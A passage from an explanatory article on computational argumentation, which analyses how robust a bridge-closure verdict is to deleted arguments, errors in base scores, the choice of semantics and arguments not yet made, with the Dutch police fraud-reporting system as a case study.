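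For trees, however, a program can avoid an exhaustive search by starting with the arguments that have no replies and working towards the root. For each argument, it records the lowest and highest strengths that each number of deletions below it can produce. Under DF-QuAD and quadratic energy, the program can calculate these values from those of the argument's replies, so its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the tree.

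When one argument can attack several others, finding a smallest reversing set is NP-hard, even without cycles. Suppose M faces one objection, which has many replies. Several counterarguments attack these replies, but a separate defender defeats each counterargument. Deleting a defender revives the counterargument it defeated, which then defeats every reply it attacks. M loses once all the replies are defeated, so the opponent must find the fewest counterarguments that together attack every reply. This is the NP-hard set cover problem. Deleting replies directly doesn't help, because each deletion removes only one reply.

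### Errors in the base scores

The verdict looks safe if only one base score is wrong. It would reverse if M's score fell below about 0.381 or A's fell below 0.10, but no error in B's or G's score alone could reverse it. If a language model assigned all the scores, however, they could all be wrong at once.

The worst case is that M, A and B are too high while G and N are too low. If every score is off by 0.04 in this way, M still wins after correction, by 0.368 to 0.360. If every score is off by 0.05, M loses by 0.355 to 0.370.

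Errors will rarely all point in the worst direction. If they are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, a linear approximation gives a chance of about 7% that they reverse the verdict. With a standard deviation of 0.10, the chance is about 23%. About 96% of the variance in M's lead comes from the base scores of M and N. To make this verdict more reliable, the town should therefore check the scores of the two proposals before those of the replies.

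Some errors are systematic, such as the overly high scores, between 0.8 and 1, that Jin and colleagues often saw. Adding the same amount to every score has little effect in the bridge debate. If every argument scores 0.1 higher, M's lead grows from 0.10 to about 0.12.

Squeezing all the scores into the top fifth of the scale is worse. If 0 becomes 0.8, 1 stays at 1 and the other scores keep their relative positions, the order of the arguments stays the same and M still wins, but only by 0.893 to 0.864. Deleting B, the point about the gauge, now reverses the decision, as deleting A does, so B is necessary to the verdict when it was not before.

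Jin and colleagues ran their benchmark tests at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from a model's output, so their results show little about how much the scores would vary between runs. A direct check would be to have several models score the arguments, with the instructions worded in several ways, and count how often each claim wins.

### Choosing another formula

The effect of a wrong score also depends on the semantics. *From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (2026) compares how three semantics respond to a single attacker or supporter. The Euler-based semantics is the most conservative, and DF-QuAD reacts most strongly. According to the paper, DF-QuAD's strong reaction is useful where safety is critical and a highly preferred argument should decide the outcome, but it may make results less robust when the preferences behind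 the scores are noisy.

The calculation under quadratic energy shows how much the formula matters. For an argument without supporters, it is

```
strength = base / (1 + attack²)
```

where *attack* is the sum of the attackers' strengths. With both replies in place, the attack on G is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1, so

```
G = 0.8 / (1 + 1.1²)   = 0.362
M = 0.5 / (1 + 0.362²) = 0.442
```

Without A, the attack on G is only 0.5, so

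```
G = 0.8 / (1 + 0.5²)  = 0.640
M = 0.5 / (1 + 0.64²) = 0.355
```

M's score is still higher than N's 0.32, so A is no longer necessary. The next table compares two kinds of robustness under three semantics. Its last row shows the worst-case test for base scores in steps of 0.01.

| | DF-QuAD | Quadratic energy | Euler-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| M's strength | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Smallest reversing set | A | A and B | None |
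| Largest error in every score that M survives | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

Under the Euler-based semantics, the verdict depends almost entirely on the two proposals' initial scores, so no deletion can reverse it, but small errors in the scores can.

Even once DF-QuAD is chosen, the verdict can still depend on a setting. ARGORA's version divides the effect of attacks and supports by a constant, normally 1. If the constant is 2, M ends at 0.38. M still wins with 0.35 when A is missing, and loses with 0.30 only when both replies are missing.

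Alfano and colleagues respond to disagreements between semantics by designing a new one meant to match people's intuitions better. Resistance to deletions is a poor reason to prefer a formula, because a formula that ignored every reply would make all verdicts immune to deletions and debate pointless. People who use a formula to decide should choose it before they know the result, then report whether other reasonable formulas give the same result.

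### Arguments nobody has made yet

A verdict may also change because the debate continues. Suppose a technician could still say that she did check the cables (T), and a laboratory could still report that it tested the gauge shortly before the inspection (K). T would attack A, and K would attack B.

*Justification, stability and relevance in incomplete argumentation frameworks* (Odekerken, Borg and Bex, 2024) studies graphs in which each argument and attack is marked as certain or uncertain. Each way of deciding which uncertain elements are present gives an ordinary graph, called a *completion*. An argument is *stable* if it has the same status in every completion.

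The bridge debate with T and K has four completions. M is out if both arguments appear and in otherwise, so M is not stable. If T were the only argument that could still appear, M would be stable, because B would defeat G even without A.

When an argument is not stable, people need to know which open questions are worth investigating. Adding or ruling out an uncertain element is *relevant* to a given status if it belongs to some minimal set of steps that makes the status stable. Supporters of closure can secure M's acceptance by ruling out either T or K, after which the other is no longer relevant, while opponents need to establish both. Relevance therefore depends on the desired status and on what is already known.

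Mailly and Rossit define stability for a debate that can only grow. They start from a fixed, finite list of all the arguments that could be made and all the attacks between them. They show that checking stability amounts to reasoning about an incomplete framework in which the arguments not yet made are uncertain. They suggest using this in automated negotiation, where an agent could give up an offer once no further argument can make its case for that offer acceptable.

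Checking stability can be hard because the number of completions doubles with each independent uncertain argument. The table shows results from Odekerken, Borg and Bex. Under stable and preferred semantics, "in" here means that the argument is in under every labelling.

| Semantics | Is M in now? | Is M in under every completion? | Is a given addition relevant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded | P-complete | coNP-complete | NP-complete |
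| Stable | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Preferred | Π₂ᵖ-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₃ᵖ-complete |

Σ₃ᵖ is one level above Σ₂ᵖ in the polynomial hierarchy. Under grounded semantics, a single completion in which M fails shows that M is not stable, and a program can check that completion quickly. Nobody knows a way to prove that M is stable that is comparably short in every case.

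A verdict can stay the same while the set of accepted arguments changes. If only T can appear, M stays in, but the accepted set {A, B, M} changes because T defeats A. Xiong and Zhang (2025), in *Relevance for Stability of Verification Status of a Set of Arguments*, study whether a given set remains acceptable as a whole. They also define *strong relevance*, which requires a step to be needed in every situation that reaches stability, not just some. In the debate with T and K, each addition would be strongly relevant to M's rejection, but ruling out T would not be strongly relevant to M's acceptance, since ruling out K would do just as well.

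Testing relevance is often easier for a fixed set of arguments than for a single argument, because the program doesn't have to search for a set that would defend it. Xiong and Zhang give polynomial-time methods for both kinds of relevance under admissible, stable and complete semantics. Preferred semantics is harder, and they found no efficient method for grounded semantics.

### Stability in police work

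The Dutch police use stability to decide when to stop asking questions. *Arguing with incomplete information* (Odekerken, 2024) describes their system, which helps people report online trade fraud, such as a web shop that takes payment and sends nothing. It has been used more than 300,000 times since September 2019. The system extracts facts from a person's written complaint and builds ASPIC+ arguments from them. It asks relevant questions as long as further answers could change its advice, then gives the advice.

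The system has 43 rules and can ask about 15 facts, each of which may be true, false or unknown. Of the 14,348,907 combinations, 5,443,200 remain after the designers excluded impossible ones. For example, someone who never ordered a package cannot have received fake proof of its delivery. In a test on 160,000 sets of known facts, the stability check took 1.7 milliseconds on average.

The check is this fast because it is an approximation. In a chapter of the *Online Handbook of Argumentation for AI*, edited by Castagna, Mumford and colleagues (2022), Odekerken explains that exact stability checking is coNP-complete even for a simple version of ASPIC+ under grounded semantics. The approximation runs in polynomial time and is *sound*, meaning that any result it reports as stable is stable, but it can miss stable cases. For the police, missing a stable case is the safer error, because it may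 lead to an unnecessary question but never to stopping too early.

Stable advice from the police system can still change when new information arrives from outside the list of questions. The system's advice agrees with the decisions of human analysts, who usually decide independently of it, in about 85% of submitted complaints. The two disagree partly because analysts decide later and may know more by then, for instance that an investigation prompted by earlier complaints has found the web shop to be fraudulent.

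### What stability assumes

Stability guarantees that a result will hold for every listed addition, provided the rules, the known facts and the attacks marked as certain do not change. It does not guarantee that the list is complete. If debaters could add any argument they liked, no accepted argument would be stable, because someone could always add an unanswered attack on it. A fraud report involves a limited set of legal questions, so a system's designers can hope to list most of what matters, but a debate between language models has no such limit.

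The list can also be too permissive. Suppose T requires the technician to have spent Monday at the bridge, while K requires her to have spent it in the laboratory. A plain incomplete framework would still include the completion with both arguments, so M would count as unstable. With structured arguments, the two premises would conflict, so no consistent set of facts could produce both arguments. Odekerken, Lehtonen and colleagues, in *Argumentative Reasoning in ASPIC+ under Incomplete Information*, therefore study stability and relevance at the level of premises and rules.

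In a graded debate, one can ask how strong a new argument would have to be to change the verdict, instead of listing the possible arguments. The table gives the strength at which a single unanswered argument, added to the debate, would make M and N tie under DF-QuAD. A stronger one would keep the bridge open.

| New argument | Strength needed for a tie |
|---|---|
| Supports N, keeping the bridge open | 0.15 |
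| Attacks M, closing the bridge | 0.24 |
| Supports G, the inspection objection | 0.25 |
| Attacks A, the point about the cables | 0.83 |
| Attacks B, the point about the gauge | None is enough |

Opponents of closure could therefore win with a fairly weak new argument, as long as it addresses the right point. Most surprisingly, a new argument supporting G can change the verdict, even though no increase in G's own base score could. DF-QuAD subtracts the support from the attacks on G, whereas a higher base score does not weaken those attacks.

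### What to report

The police's second system, which helps analysts identify fraudulent web shops, is a useful model because it can show both what would change its advice and how to check it. For example, it can report that a shop seems honest, but that its advice would change if payments went to a foreign bank account, which the analyst can find out by making a payment.

A fair robustness report for the bridge would be similarly specific:

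- Under DF-QuAD, the town closes the bridge by 0.42 to 0.32. Removing the point about the cables reverses the decision, but removing the point about the gauge does not.
- The decision survives errors of 0.04 in every base score at once, but can fail if the errors reach 0.05.
- Quadratic energy and the Euler-based semantics also favour closure, but under them the point about the cables is not necessary.
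- An unanswered objection to closure with a strength above 0.24 would reverse the decision, as would a new argument for keeping the bridge open with a strength above 0.15.

The report should also state who drew the graph and assigned the scores, and which changes nobody tested. If a judge decided from the transcript, the report should also state how many times the judge was rerun and what share of those runs favoured each option.
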